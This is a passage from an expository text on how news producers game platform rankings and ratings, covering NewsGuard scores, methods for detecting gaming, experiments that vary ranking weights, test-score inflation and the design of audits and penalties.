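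Some changes fall between a notice and better reporting. NewsGuard's 2022 announcement describes a French health site that met the standard for responsible reporting by adding a note to its homeopathy stories saying that the science behind such treatments is unproven. The stories remained, but readers who noticed the note could judge them better. Of the announcement's 13 examples of improvement, eight involve only disclosures or labels, such as naming the owner or marking opinion pieces. The others include three sites that started or improved their corrections and an Italian daily that met the standard for responsible reporting.

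When NewsGuard first announced that more than 500 sites had improved, Nieman Lab took this to mean that they had "tweaked their online presence with some extra info" to raise their ratings. According to MediaPost's *500 Websites Improved Trust Practices Through Rating Process*, the 500 included hundreds of sites owned by one company, GateHouse Media. One decision at a head office can add a notice to hundreds of sites, so the number of sites overstates how many publishers changed their minds.

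Steven Brill, one of NewsGuard's chief executives, more or less accepts the sceptics' description. He said in the 2022 announcement that the publishers had "gamed" the system and called this "a feature, not a bug", because NewsGuard wants publishers to know their scores and improve them. He is largely right about the disclosure criteria, since a site that truthfully names its owner has improved on disclosure even if it did so to raise its score.

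Brill's argument is weaker if people take the total score as a guide to whether they can believe a site's stories. The *Detroit Metro Times*, an alternative weekly, reached 100 points after disclosing its liberal agenda on its "About" page. The disclosure was useful to readers of that page, but it did not by itself make the paper's reporting more accurate. By contrast, the French site AmelioreTaSante.com rose from 54.5 to 77.5 points in September 2025 after it stopped publishing unsupported health claims, particularly about natural remedies. Like the Italian MPs, it improved by leaving out false statements, and its readers no longer risk acting on them.

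In its report for 2025 under the European Union's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, NewsGuard counts 2,230 improved sites since 2018, only 89 more than in October 2022. It had rated 12,258 sites by the time of the 2025 report, so the share that had improved was down to about 18%, although the company's *Updates to Ratings* page still has "nearly 1/4". Newly rated sites have had less time to respond, so the lower share doesn't prove that publishers have lost interest.

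According to the same report, 69 French-, Italian- and German-language sites raised their ratings in 2025 alone, and 12 sites in those languages crossed the 60-point line after improving their practices. If all 69 were new to the total, only 20 of the sites added since the 2022 count would come from other languages or earlier years. More likely, NewsGuard counts each site only once however often it improves, or has not kept the total up to date.

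### What moves the scores

A publisher's score can also rise when the publisher has not changed what it publishes. In its first year, NewsGuard gave the *Daily Mail*'s website a failing rating, then reversed it after talks with one of the newspaper's executives. Nieman Lab quotes NewsGuard as saying that the site's objections were right in some important respects "and we were wrong". Anyone who looked only at the scores might have thought that the *Mail* had improved its journalism.

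An average across many sites can also change because new sites are added, even if no existing site's score changes. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) found that the ratings in NewsGuard's database had been fairly stable since 2022. In their slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), they add that individual scores rarely change, and that the average drops because NewsGuard adds new sites with low scores.

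Suppose a database contains ten sites with an average score of 70 points. Four of them start naming their editors and gain 5 points each, which raises the average to 72. NewsGuard then adds five poor sites with 30 points each, and the average falls to 58, even though nobody's journalism got worse and four sites became more open. A change in the mix of countries can also move the average. The Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025) reports an average of 57 for American sites and 77 for German ones, so adding typical American sites to a mostly German list would lower its average. Finding out whether producers improved requires following the same sites over time and checking which of the nine criteria they started to meet.

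Labels that divide sites into trustworthy and untrustworthy make the problem worse. When the site with 57.5 points starts naming its authors, every link to it changes from untrustworthy to trustworthy on the same day. A researcher who counts links to untrustworthy sites could then report a fall in misinformation even though people are sharing the same articles. Lühring and colleagues recommend using the points instead of the two labels. But points still describe whole sites, and *Friends as Sensors* (2026) notes that such ratings cannot assess the accuracy of an individual article.

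Publishers may soon have more reason to care about the 60-point line. The Pew Research Center reports that NewsGuard is launching an AI chatbot that answers questions about the news using only sources it rates as reliable, and that NewsGuard says it will share revenue with them. NewsGuard counts 12,000 such sites. For a publisher just below the line, naming its writers is probably the quickest way to qualify, while a publisher that scores 40 because it prints falsehoods would have to stop printing them.

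### The four responses compared

A platform that saw only the results in the second column of this table could easily take all four responses for better journalism.

| Response | What the score shows | What changed | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: Italian MPs | A larger share of checkable claims is true | Fewer false statements, no more correct ones, and probably fewer statements overall | People who would have believed the false statements |
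| Selection: German newspapers | More substantive political news on Facebook | Which stories the newspapers posted | Facebook users who don't read the newspapers elsewhere |
| Packaging: American newspapers | Online headlines closer in slant to print | The wording of headlines, but not the articles | People who read only the headline, if the print wording was fairer |
| Policy adoption: sites rated by NewsGuard | More criteria met | Mostly disclosures and labels in NewsGuard's examples, sometimes corrections or reporting | People who want to know who is behind a site, and all its readers where the reporting changed |

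## What a platform can infer from producers' behaviour

A platform knows the score of everything the *Courier* has published, the features behind each score, and how those features changed whenever the ranking formula did. No reader or outside researcher has records this complete. Checking stories by hand is expensive, and these records can help the platform decide which producers to check first for gaming. To find out whether a rewarded feature makes stories better, the platform also needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the score, and it usually needs to change the ranking deliberately.

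### Why a high score is weak evidence of gaming

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, look for gaming without a list of known offenders. Their main example is American health insurance. The government pays insurers more for patients with certain diagnoses, so an insurer can earn more by reporting illnesses that its patients don't have. This practice, called upcoding, costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year, and auditors cannot investigate every insurer.

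In the model, an insurer chooses what share x of its patients to report as having an illness. It picks the x that maximises

R(x) − λ · c(x − d)

R is the payment, d is the true share, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ is the insurer's unwillingness to game. The higher λ is, the closer the insurer stays to the truth. R and c are the same for every insurer.

Chang and colleagues give an example in which the payment equals x and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. The insurer's best choice is then x = d + 1/(2λ), which gives these results for two insurers:

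| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness to game (λ) | 10 | 30 |
| True share of patients with the illness | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Exaggeration, 1/(2λ) | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Reported share | 0.10 | 0.137 |
| Lowest λ that fits the report | 5 | 3.66 |

An auditor sees only the reported shares. Insurer A's λ would be infinite if its reported 10% were entirely true, and 1/(2 × 0.10), or 5, if it were entirely invented. The auditor can therefore conclude only that A's λ is at least 5 and that B's is at least 3.66. An auditor who relied on these lower bounds would investigate B first, although A exaggerates three times as much and B reports more illness mainly because its patients are sicker.

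A platform could make the same mistake with links. A site that covers the courts has a public document to link to for almost every story, while a site that covers school football has hardly any. If the platform treated many links as a sign of padding, it would suspect the court reporters first, even if they had read every judgment they linked to.

### Comparing producers on the same material

Chang and colleagues address this by comparing what the two insurers would have reported for the same patients. For B's patients, A would have reported 0.12 + 0.05, or 17%, while B reported 13.7%. For A's patients, B would have reported 6.7%, while A reported 10%. A's figure is 3.3 points higher in both cases, so A is more willing to game. Chang and colleagues prove that such comparisons rank all the insurers correctly, even though each λ remains unknown.

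Nobody can observe what insurer A would report for insurer B's patients, so the method estimates it from similar patients whom A does insure. It treats the choice of insurer like a medical treatment and estimates its causal effect on the diagnosis. This works only if the records include everything that affects both a patient's health and their choice of insurer, and if every kind of patient has some chance of being with every insurer. A platform could likewise compare how many links two sites add to council stories of similar length and difficulty, but only if both sites cover the council.

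In simulated data with 20 producers who worked in very different circumstances, one version of the method found 86% of the five worst offenders within seven audits, compared with 52% for a standard technique that looks for unusual records. When all the producers worked in the same circumstances, this version had no advantage. Chang and colleagues built the simulation to satisfy the method's assumptions, so the results show what the method can do when those assumptions hold.

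Chang and colleagues also tried the method on the records of 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, treating each state as a single producer. The method ranked states by how readily their doctors and hospitals seemed to diagnose diabetes in similar patients. They then compared this ranking with 104 statistics about health care in each state. Of the five statistics with the strongest positive correlations, four measured how common for-profit providers were, which fits an existing suspicion that such providers upcode more.

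The evidence is weak, though. The strongest of these correlations was 0.29, and it was the only one of the five to pass the usual 5% significance test. Among 104 statistics, about five would be expected to pass by chance. A state is also not a single decision-maker, so even a correct ranking would not identify who was gaming.

The method's most important assumption is that gaming explains every difference that remains once the patients are alike. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the quality of care. Doctors who test more of their patients will find more diabetes, and the method would count the extra diagnoses as gaming.

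For content, this assumption is even harder to defend. In the insurance model, the true share depends only on the patients, because their insurer doesn't affect whether they have diabetes. But the quality of an article depends on who reports it. Suppose that on comparable council stories, the *Courier* averages six links and its rival, the *Eastport Herald*, averages three. The method would rank the *Courier* as more willing to game. But if the *Courier*'s reporters had read five of the six documents they linked to and the *Herald*'s had read none of their three, the *Courier* would have padded each story with one link and the *Herald* with three.

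*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) includes a model closer to this situation, in which people can improve, game or do both, and their true quality depends on the mix. A platform cannot tell improvement from gaming by ranking producers on how much they do what it rewards.

The ranking may still help a platform decide whom to audit first, as long as the platform does not lower anyone's position on that basis alone. Chang and colleagues suggest first running the method alongside existing audits without acting on its results. They also warn that some accused producers will be less able than others to defend themselves. A two-person newsroom, for example, may have nobody free to answer a platform's questions about its links.

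### Rule changes as experiments

A platform can learn more by changing what it rewards. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) imagine a university that has found that applicants' success can be predicted from their school grades and the make of car their parents drive to the visit day. If the university rewards grades, applicants study harder and later do better in their courses. If it rewards cars, families rent expensive ones and the students do no better. When the university next updates its formula, it will find that cars predict success less well than before, and will give them less weight.

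The university's old records could not have shown this, just as an archive of articles cannot show whether links improve accuracy. If every article in the archive had the same number of links as checked facts, a formula that credited links would fit as well as one that credited checked facts. The links formula would start to fit worse when sites added links without checking more facts.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, a platform that keeps refitting its formula to new data will learn the true effect of any feature that enough producers change, but cannot learn the effect of features that nobody changes. In one of their examples, the second of two features affects quality twice as much as the first, but the initial formula gives more weight to the first, so everyone changes only that one. The platform learns the first feature's effect correctly but gives the second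 no weight, so producers never have a reason to change it. On a news platform, the first feature might be links and the second the number of people interviewed.

One solution is to put heavy weight on features that producers have not yet tried to change, but the platform may have to reward a feature for months to find out that it is worthless.

The proof also assumes that producers really change the feature rather than fake it. If a platform rewards sites for listing source documents, and sites respond by listing ones they never opened, accuracy won't rise, and the platform might wrongly conclude that reading documents doesn't help.

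Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, deal with a related problem, which is that hidden differences between people can affect both their features and their results. They treat the scoring rule as what statisticians call an instrument. An instrument has to meet three conditions:

1. It changes the feature.
2. It affects the outcome only through the features being measured.
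3. It is unrelated to hidden differences between the people or producers.

A method that estimates causal effects from changes in the scoring rule was tested on partly invented admissions data in which SAT scores had no effect on university grades. Advantaged students had both higher scores and higher grades, so ordinary regression wrongly credited every 100 SAT points with about 0.05 of a grade point. The method's estimate moved towards the correct answer, zero, as the number of applicants grew. Changing the rule is an intervention, so the method avoids the difficulty of finding causes in archived data.

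### An experiment with links

Suppose a platform has fact-checkers read a random sample of articles and finds that the share of supported claims is 4 percentage points higher for each extra link in an article. It then gives links more weight in its ranking for a randomly chosen half of its producers and tells those producers about the change. Three months later, it compares the two halves.

| Weight on links | Links per article | Supported claims |
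|---|---|---|
| Old | 5 | 70% |
| Higher | 8 | 71.5% |
| Difference | 3 | 1.5 points |

The higher weight added 3 links and raised supported claims by 1.5 points, or 0.5 points per added link. If the raw correlation had measured the effect of linking, 3 more links would have raised supported claims by 12 points. Most of the correlation must therefore come from something else, probably that careful sites both link more and check more.

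This division is the simplest case of two-stage least squares, the method Harris and colleagues use. The full version estimates how the rule changes each feature and how it changes the outcome, then works out what effect each feature must have to account for both. If the platform rewards both links and named sources, it has to vary the two weights separately, because if it always raised them together, it could not tell which feature had helped.

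The figure of 0.5 is an average over the links that producers added because of the higher weight. Each link might have raised supported claims by about 0.5 points, or one link in eight might have come from a reporter who read the document and raised them by 4 points, while the other seven had no effect. The platform could calculate separate figures for large and small newsrooms, but not for the *Courier* alone, because nobody can observe what the *Courier* would have published in the same months under the old weight.

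The experiment also needs many producers. Suppose the share of supported claims has a standard deviation of 20 points across sites. With 1,000 sites in each half, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.5-point difference runs from about −0.3 to 3.3, so the platform could not rule out that the higher weight had no effect. With 5,000 in each half, it runs from about 0.7 to 2.3, or from 0.24 to 0.76 points per link. A platform that ranks millions of creators easily has enough producers for this, unlike one that ranks a few hundred newspapers.

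Giving producers different weights at random may seem unfair. Harris and colleagues suggest varying the weights only slightly around a reasonable rule, but under their error bound, halving the variance of the weights quadruples the number of observations a platform needs for the same precision.

### When the experiment misleads

The instrument's second condition, the exclusion assumption, is that the higher weight affects supported claims only by changing the number of links. It would fail in the overworked newsroom described earlier, where reporters who spend longer on links spend less time phoning people. Suppose the three added links raise supported claims by 3 points, while the lost phone calls lower them by 1.5. The platform would measure a gain of 1.5 points and estimate that each link adds 0.5 points, when each actually adds 1.

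Harris and colleagues assume that the hidden differences between people are fixed, like a student's family background. They contrast this with an earlier model by Shavit and colleagues, in which people can also change hidden attributes that affect the outcome, such as how safely they drive. The scoring rule is not a valid instrument in that model. Newsrooms seem closer to the Shavit model, because editors can change how much checking they do, and this is largely hidden from the platform.

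But the platform can find out whether the higher weight made content better without the exclusion assumption, by comparing the two random halves. Supported claims rose by 1.5 points, and that gain is real whether it came from the links, from extra checking, or from a mixture of gains and losses. In terms of the causal definition, 1.5 points is the difference in I(f) between the new rule and the old one, with supported claims as Y. The platform does need the exclusion assumption to credit the gain to links, for example to predict what a different weight would do.

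Harris and colleagues' method can use past changes to a platform's formula instead of an experiment, but only if those changes were unrelated to hidden differences between producers. Platforms often change their rules in response to what producers are doing. If a platform raised the weight on links because accuracy was falling, and accuracy kept falling for the same reasons, the higher weight would look harmful even if it had helped.

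Even a randomised experiment can go wrong when producers compete for the same readers. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ba, 2023) explains the difficulty, drawing on work at LinkedIn. The platform has to rank the two groups' items with different models, then merge them into one feed for each reader. When a site under the new, higher weight moves up, it pushes another site down. If the sites that lose readers respond by cutting their fact-checking, the sites under the new weight will look better by comparison without having improved. Wang and Ba propose a way of merging the rankings that measures the effect on producers more accurately. It would not stop sites under the old weight from hearing about the new one and adding links as a precaution.

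Harris and colleagues also assume that people know the rule and respond to it in the way that benefits them most. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested how people actually respond. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some lenders' apps do, and paid them according to rules the app assigned at random each week. Under one rule, people earned 3 Kenyan shillings for every text they sent. People changed the behaviour that earned money, but some could game the rules more easily than others, with a 2.5-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

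This experiment measured how much each behaviour changed, but did not measure whether anything improved. Björkegren and colleagues' model leaves out behaviour changes that raise the true outcome. That omission is reasonable when the outcome is income and the behaviour is sending texts. A platform that ran only this part of the experiment would learn that links are easy to add, but not whether adding them makes articles more accurate.

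A platform can best measure how many links each site naturally uses before it starts to reward them, because later counts include the response to the reward. The appendix to a later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), shows how to estimate people's natural behaviour once rewards exist. However, the method still needs random variation in the reward for each behaviour, and the result depends more heavily on the model being right. A platform that plans to rank by sourcing would therefore benefit from recording its producers' behaviour before it announces the change.

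### Bunching just above a threshold

A platform that can't run experiments can still look for signs of gaming in its ordinary records. Suppose it labels sites "well sourced" if they score 70 or more, and a few months later 40 sites score from 70 to 72 while only five score from 67 to 69. This jump at the cutoff suggests that some sites were aiming for it.

A site can raise its score from 65 to the 70 needed for a label by reporting better or by padding, and either way the label gives it no reason to go further. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a threshold that people can reach either way. When improvement doesn't take too much effort, a low threshold leads some unqualified people to improve and many to manipulate their features. Raising the threshold leads most of them to improve, because manipulation no longer gets them far enough. A platform could see sites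 gather just above the threshold in both cases.

People also stop at round numbers to meet personal goals. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, studied GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub used to display how many days in a row each developer had contributed. More than 1,600 developers in the study had joined challenges to write code for 100 days in a row, and many stopped after reaching day 100 but before day 105. This pattern continued after GitHub removed the public counter. Those developers were aiming at a number, but they may well have spent the 100 days learning to program.

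If scores don't bunch just above a cut-off, that doesn't rule out gaming. Producers who don't know exactly where the cut-off is, or whose scores vary from week to week, have reason to overshoot it. If the platform ranks by the score itself, without a label or cut-off, there is no threshold for scores to bunch above.

### Unrewarded features that do not move

Better reporting usually also shows up in features of a story that the platform doesn't reward. A reporter who reads a bus contract may mention its expiry date or quote a clause that no other article has. If a site's links double while everything else about its stories stays the same, the added links may be padding.

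When producers improve only the feature that a ranking rewards, the improvement may be real but narrow. Suppose the *Courier*'s reporters have always read the documents behind their stories but never linked to them. If they start linking because of the ranking, the sourcing is better because readers can now check the stories for themselves. Nothing else changes because the reporting was already good. An overworked newsroom can even improve its sourcing while publishing fewer photographs, which the ranking doesn't reward.

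Unrewarded features can also change when people are gaming. In the Kenyan experiment, paying people for outgoing calls that nobody answered also seemed to raise the number of texts they sent, although the result just missed significance at the usual 5% level. Likewise, a language model that a site uses to add links might also add dates, names and longer explanations. The platform would see several features rise together, as it would expect from better reporting, even though they all came from the same rewrite, which took little effort.

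The sign is more useful when the platform knows how producers work and can pick a feature that changes when they do more reporting but not when they add padding. The platform also has to keep that feature out of the ranking. If sites learn that it looks for contract clauses when deciding whom to investigate, they can use a language model to add those too.

### Reversal when the reward ends

If producers do something only for a reward, they should stop when the reward is removed. GitHub removed its streak counters without warning in May 2016, and Moldon and colleagues examined what happened next using data on 433,138 developers. Among streaks of at least 14 days, the share that exceeded 100 days fell from 4.4% in early 2016 to 2.0% in early 2017. Within streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with only one contribution fell from 36% in the year before the change to 32% in the year after.

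The drop in single-contribution days suggests that some developers had been making a token contribution to keep their streak going. But the share of such days was still nearly nine-tenths of its earlier level after the counter was removed, so a single contribution in a day is poor evidence that a developer was trying to maintain a streak. Moldon and colleagues suspect that contributions made for a streak were not very productive, but they did not measure the quality of the code.

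Real improvement can also stop when the reward for it ends, as when the *Courier* goes back to rewriting press releases. Gaming can continue after the reward ends, because a site that has set up software to add links to every story may leave it running for years rather than make the effort to turn it off.

A platform learns more from ending a reward if it measures quality at the same time. Suppose it returns links to their old weight and sites drop the three links they had added. If supported claims also fall by 1.5 points, the added links probably came with real work that the sites could not or would not continue without the reward. If supported claims don't change, either the links never helped or reporters have kept the habit of checking. To judge which is more likely, the platform can look at whether supported claims rose when the reward began.

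## Audits on evidence the ranking does not use

To learn whether extra links have made stories more accurate, a platform can have fact-checkers count how many claims have support. That count helps only if sites cannot raise it the same way they raise their sourcing scores. An out-of-band audit checks quality using evidence that the ranking does not use and that producers cannot easily target. The term comes from computer security, where "out of band" means through a separate channel, such as a phone call from a bank to confirm an online transfer.

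An audit of the *Courier*'s sourcing would have to meet four conditions:

1. The auditors measure the same construct as the ranking. Finding that the site is no more civil than before would not show whether its sourcing has improved.
2. They use different evidence. The classifier counts links in the story, so the auditors get the contract from the town hall and phone the bus company.
3. Nobody at the site can predict which stories they will choose.
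4. The audit does not change the features that the ranking scores. If auditors ask reporters for missing links and the reporters add them, the audit itself has raised the sourcing score.

The print editions that Garz and Szucs compared with German newspapers' Facebook posts are evidence of this kind, since Facebook did not rank them.

### Two tests of the same pupils

American education researchers have used such audits for decades. Many school districts and states attach rewards and penalties to test results, which gives teachers a reason to raise scores by any means available. When scores rise more than pupils' knowledge does, researchers call this score inflation.

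Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) describes one of the first studies of the problem, by Daniel Koretz of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues. The study, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), gave pupils an unfamiliar test of the same content as their usual one. In one large district, pupils knew much less reading and maths than their usual scores suggested. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critical article, objects that the study identified neither the district nor the tests, which makes the result hard for others to check.

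A later RAND study, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), used public results to compare two tests. Texas pupils had to pass the state's own test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and its results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. The other test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), samples pupils across the country, and its results had no consequences for pupils or teachers.

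Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders' reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the TAAS but only 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the TAAS, up to 0.49, but only 0.15 on NAEP. Reading scores also rose nationally. White pupils in Texas gained only 0.08 more on NAEP than white pupils nationwide, and the state's other pupils gained no more than the national average. For white pupils, the NAEP gain beyond the national trend was therefore about a quarter of the TAAS gain.

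The gap between white and black pupils also changed differently on the two tests. It grew slightly on NAEP but shrank on the TAAS, until the TAAS gap was about half as large as the NAEP gap. A platform could be misled in the same way if small newsrooms seemed to be catching up with large ones on its sourcing score.

Texas fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations in maths on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national trend. Their gains on TAAS, the state test, were larger over a similar period, so the TAAS rise was probably part real improvement and part inflation.

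Klein and colleagues do not know why the test results diverged, but they think narrow preparation for the TAAS is a plausible reason. Texas published the questions after each round, and the next year's questions were much like them. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. NAEP is harder to prepare for because each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, trained administrators, not teachers, give the test, and schools do not receive individual scores.

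Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But the correlation between schools' averages on TAAS maths and on another maths test was only 0.02, compared with 0.46 among individual pupils. The TAAS could still help tell strong pupils from weak ones, but it seemed useless for telling which schools were better. With only 20 schools, though, the true correlation between school averages could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5, and Klein and colleagues warn that the schools did not represent the state.

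### What can go wrong with the comparison

Gains on two tests can differ even if nobody has gamed either. The tests may cover different skills, and pupils may not try as hard on a test when nothing depends on the result. Lower effort would not distort the gains if it stayed the same from year to year, but a difference in content could.

People can also draw different conclusions from the same audit. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how another RAND team celebrated Texas's gains on NAEP shortly before Klein and colleagues called the state's progress mostly unremarkable. The other team had adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and used the data to answer different questions. An auditor should therefore choose the comparison before seeing the results.

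A change in who takes the test is harder to notice. Kentucky's average NAEP reading score rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a gain of 5.9 points with a standard error of 2.1. But Lauress Wise found that the share of pupils left out of the average because of disabilities or limited English had grown from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the extra 5% of pupils had averaged 180 points, including them would have lowered the 1998 average to about 215.5 and the gain to 3.9 points, which is not statistically significant.

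The same could happen to an audit of news. If reviewers skip stories behind a paywall, and a site moves its weakest stories there, its audited quality rises even though its reporting hasn't changed.

### Auditing a change to the ranking

Suppose a platform gives sourcing more weight in its ranking for Eastport's county in March but doesn't change the neighbouring county's ranking until September. Auditors save a copy of every story from the three months before the March change and the three months after it, so that sites can't affect the audit by correcting or deleting stories once they learn of it. They draw 400 stories at random from each period and one factual claim at random from each story.

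Trained reviewers trace each claim to its source. To check the price of the bus deal, they read the contract. For a quotation, they ask the person who supposedly said it, and for a claim from an anonymous source, they might ask to see the reporter's notes in confidence. The reviewers do not know which period a story comes from, and they work from copies without links. Links make claims easier to trace, so support might otherwise seem to rise only because reviewers were finding the sources more often.

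Suppose they find support for 70% of claims before the change and 76% after it. If the claims are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 400 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 400) ≈ 0.031

or about 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 12.1 points, so even 800 traced claims cannot quite rule out that nothing improved.

Taking ten claims from each of 40 stories would save the reviewers time, but claims in the same story tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the standard error rises to 5.2 points, and the 400 claims provide about as much information as 143 independent ones.

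Support could also have risen for reasons unrelated to the ranking, perhaps because the state began to put public contracts online, which helped reporters everywhere. The auditors therefore draw the same samples from the neighbouring county, where support rises from 71% to 73%. The estimated effect of the new weight is 6 − 2, or 4 points. Its standard error is about 4.5 points because it combines the errors of four samples.

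The auditors would need about 3,900 claims in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points. At half an hour per claim, that is nearly 8,000 hours of work. A large platform can do this for a major change to its ranking, but not for every site. With 40 claims from the *Courier* before the change and 40 after it, the standard error would be almost 10 points.

The platform also wants to know whether its score has become inflated. Suppose the average sourcing score rose from 0.50 to 0.62 over the same months. Support shouldn't be expected to rise in the same proportion, because the score predicted it imperfectly even before the change. A fairer test compares stories with the same score before and after the change. If reviewers found support for 80% of claims in stories that scored between 0.6 and 0.7 before the change, but only 76% in such stories afterwards, the score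 now overstates quality. This can happen even while average support rises, much as in Texas maths.

### How likely detection has to be

NAEP measured what pupils knew without rewarding or punishing anyone. A platform can also penalize producers who fail an audit, so that they have less reason to fake quality. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models how much auditing this takes.

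In their example, a loan applicant falls just short of the score needed for approval. The applicant can earn a credential, which takes 0.6 units of effort, fake a higher income for 0.3, or overstate savings and other assets for 0.2. Approval is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so an applicant who is caught ends up 2 units worse off than one who gets away with it. The total expected loss from a fake is the effort it takes plus twice the chance of detection.

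| Chance of detection | Overstating assets | Faking income | Earning the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

At 5%, overstating assets is still the cheapest option. At 40%, earning the credential is. In general, a fake stops paying when

chance of detection × loss from being caught ≥ cost of honest effort − cost of the fake

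For assets, the right-hand side is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.4/2, or 20%. For income, the threshold is 15%. A lender that audited only assets would push applicants into faking income instead, so it has to audit both.

The same calculation applies to the *Courier* after its language model made padding faster. Faking an hour's reporting then took only 51 minutes, so no weights could make reporting the better choice. If a site that is caught loses the equivalent of three hours of staff time, a 5% chance of detection makes up the nine-minute difference (0.05 × 180 = 9). Audits therefore let a platform keep rewarding links, which it might have to stop doing if it had no way to check them.

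The chance of detecting a fake is lower than the share of stories audited, because auditors miss some fakes. If they catch 80% of the fakes they audit, they have to audit a quarter of all stories to have a 20% chance of detecting a fake.

Producers also differ in how much they have to lose, since an anonymous page can reopen under another name. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that auditing at a single rate deters the producers with the most to lose, and that catching the rest may not be worthwhile. Some gaming can therefore remain even when a platform designs its audits well.

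Producers who stop faking don't always start to improve. Suppose honest effort would cost a two-person newsroom 1.3 units, more than the reward of 1. The newsroom keeps faking until the chance of detection reaches 40%, and then gives up. On a platform, giving up might mean that it stops covering contracts, which is avoidance.

### False accusations and harsh penalties

Auditors sometimes accuse honest producers. A reviewer might fail to find a document that the reporter really had, or phone a spokesman who denies an accurate quotation. Suppose an audit is one-twentieth as likely to flag an honest producer as to catch a fake. If it has a 20% chance of catching a fake, it wrongly flags 10 of every 1,000 honest producers, and if that chance rises to 40%, it wrongly flags 20.

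If 20% was already enough to stop the faking, the second ten are harmed with no benefit. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, in a simple version of their model, the best amount of auditing is usually the least that deters gaming. If auditing goes far enough beyond that level, honest producers may stop taking part for fear of a false accusation.

A platform can also choose between frequent detection and harsh penalties. A 20% chance of losing 2 units deters producers as much as a 2% chance of losing 20. The second option needs far fewer audits, so a company that ignores the harm to the falsely accused will prefer it.

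With the error rate above, the first option wrongly penalizes 10 in 1,000 honest producers by 2 units each, and the second wrongly penalizes 1 in 1,000 by 20 units. The total loss is the same, but one large loss can do more harm than ten small ones, for instance by closing a newspaper. If harm grows with the square of the loss, the second option does ten times as much harm as the first. When Ebrahimi and Franceschetti include this harm, the best policy detects more and punishes less.

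In that version of the model, the best penalty does not depend on how much effort faking saves. If producers get a faster padding tool, the platform should therefore audit more and leave the penalty unchanged.

Penalties also change what an audit measures. If the *Courier* checks its stories more carefully because it fears being caught, a rise in support reflects the audit as well as the ranking. To measure the effect of the ranking alone, a platform could audit some sites without penalty and tell them so in advance.

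### Whom to audit and what else to pay for

In *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023) study how a decision-maker with a fixed number of audits can get people to change their real circumstances instead of lying about them. They call the real change "recourse", such as paying off a debt before applying for a loan. They prove that the best policy is to give everyone the rule approves an equal chance of being audited.

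This is surprising because auditors would normally look first at the most suspicious reports. But in the model, the decision-maker announces its policy in advance, and a liar can make one false report as easily as another. If the platform audited stories with ten links more often than stories with six, producers who pad their stories with links would stop at six.

This result seems to conflict with the method of Chang and colleagues, which picks out the producers most likely to be gaming. The two approaches differ partly in purpose, since auditing every producer with equal probability deters faking best, while targeted audits catch more of those who fake anyway. The choice between them also depends on whether producers can easily copy whatever makes others look innocent. A platform might reasonably choose most of its audits at random and use the rest on suspects.

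Only a few stories can be at the top of a feed. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) shows that the best audit policy is harder to find when places are scarce, although random audits of the winners come close to it. Honesty is still the best choice if there are enough audits or the fine is large enough. Suppose 20 stories each get a top place worth 1 unit, and the platform audits four of them at random. A faker has a 20% chance of losing the place and paying a fine, so a fine of 4 units removes any expected gain from faking (0.2 × (1 + 4) = 1).

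In the later paper, Estornell and colleagues also let the decision-maker spend part of its audit budget on making real change cheaper. Suppose a budget of nine units pays for nine audits, and spending b units on subsidies divides the cost of honest work by b + 1. The best split is four units for subsidies and five for audits. Audits then deter faking only five-ninths as strongly, but honest work costs a fifth as much. Producers will therefore choose honest work at original costs up to 2.8 times the highest they would accept if the whole budget went to audits. For a news platform, the subsidy could again be access to court records.

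The number of penalties is a poor guide to whether audits are working. Estornell and colleagues find that people pay the most in fines at middling levels of auditing, because few fakers get caught when audits are rare and few people fake when audits are frequent. A platform that punishes fewer sites this year than last may have deterred faking, or it may be auditing less.

### Who does the auditing

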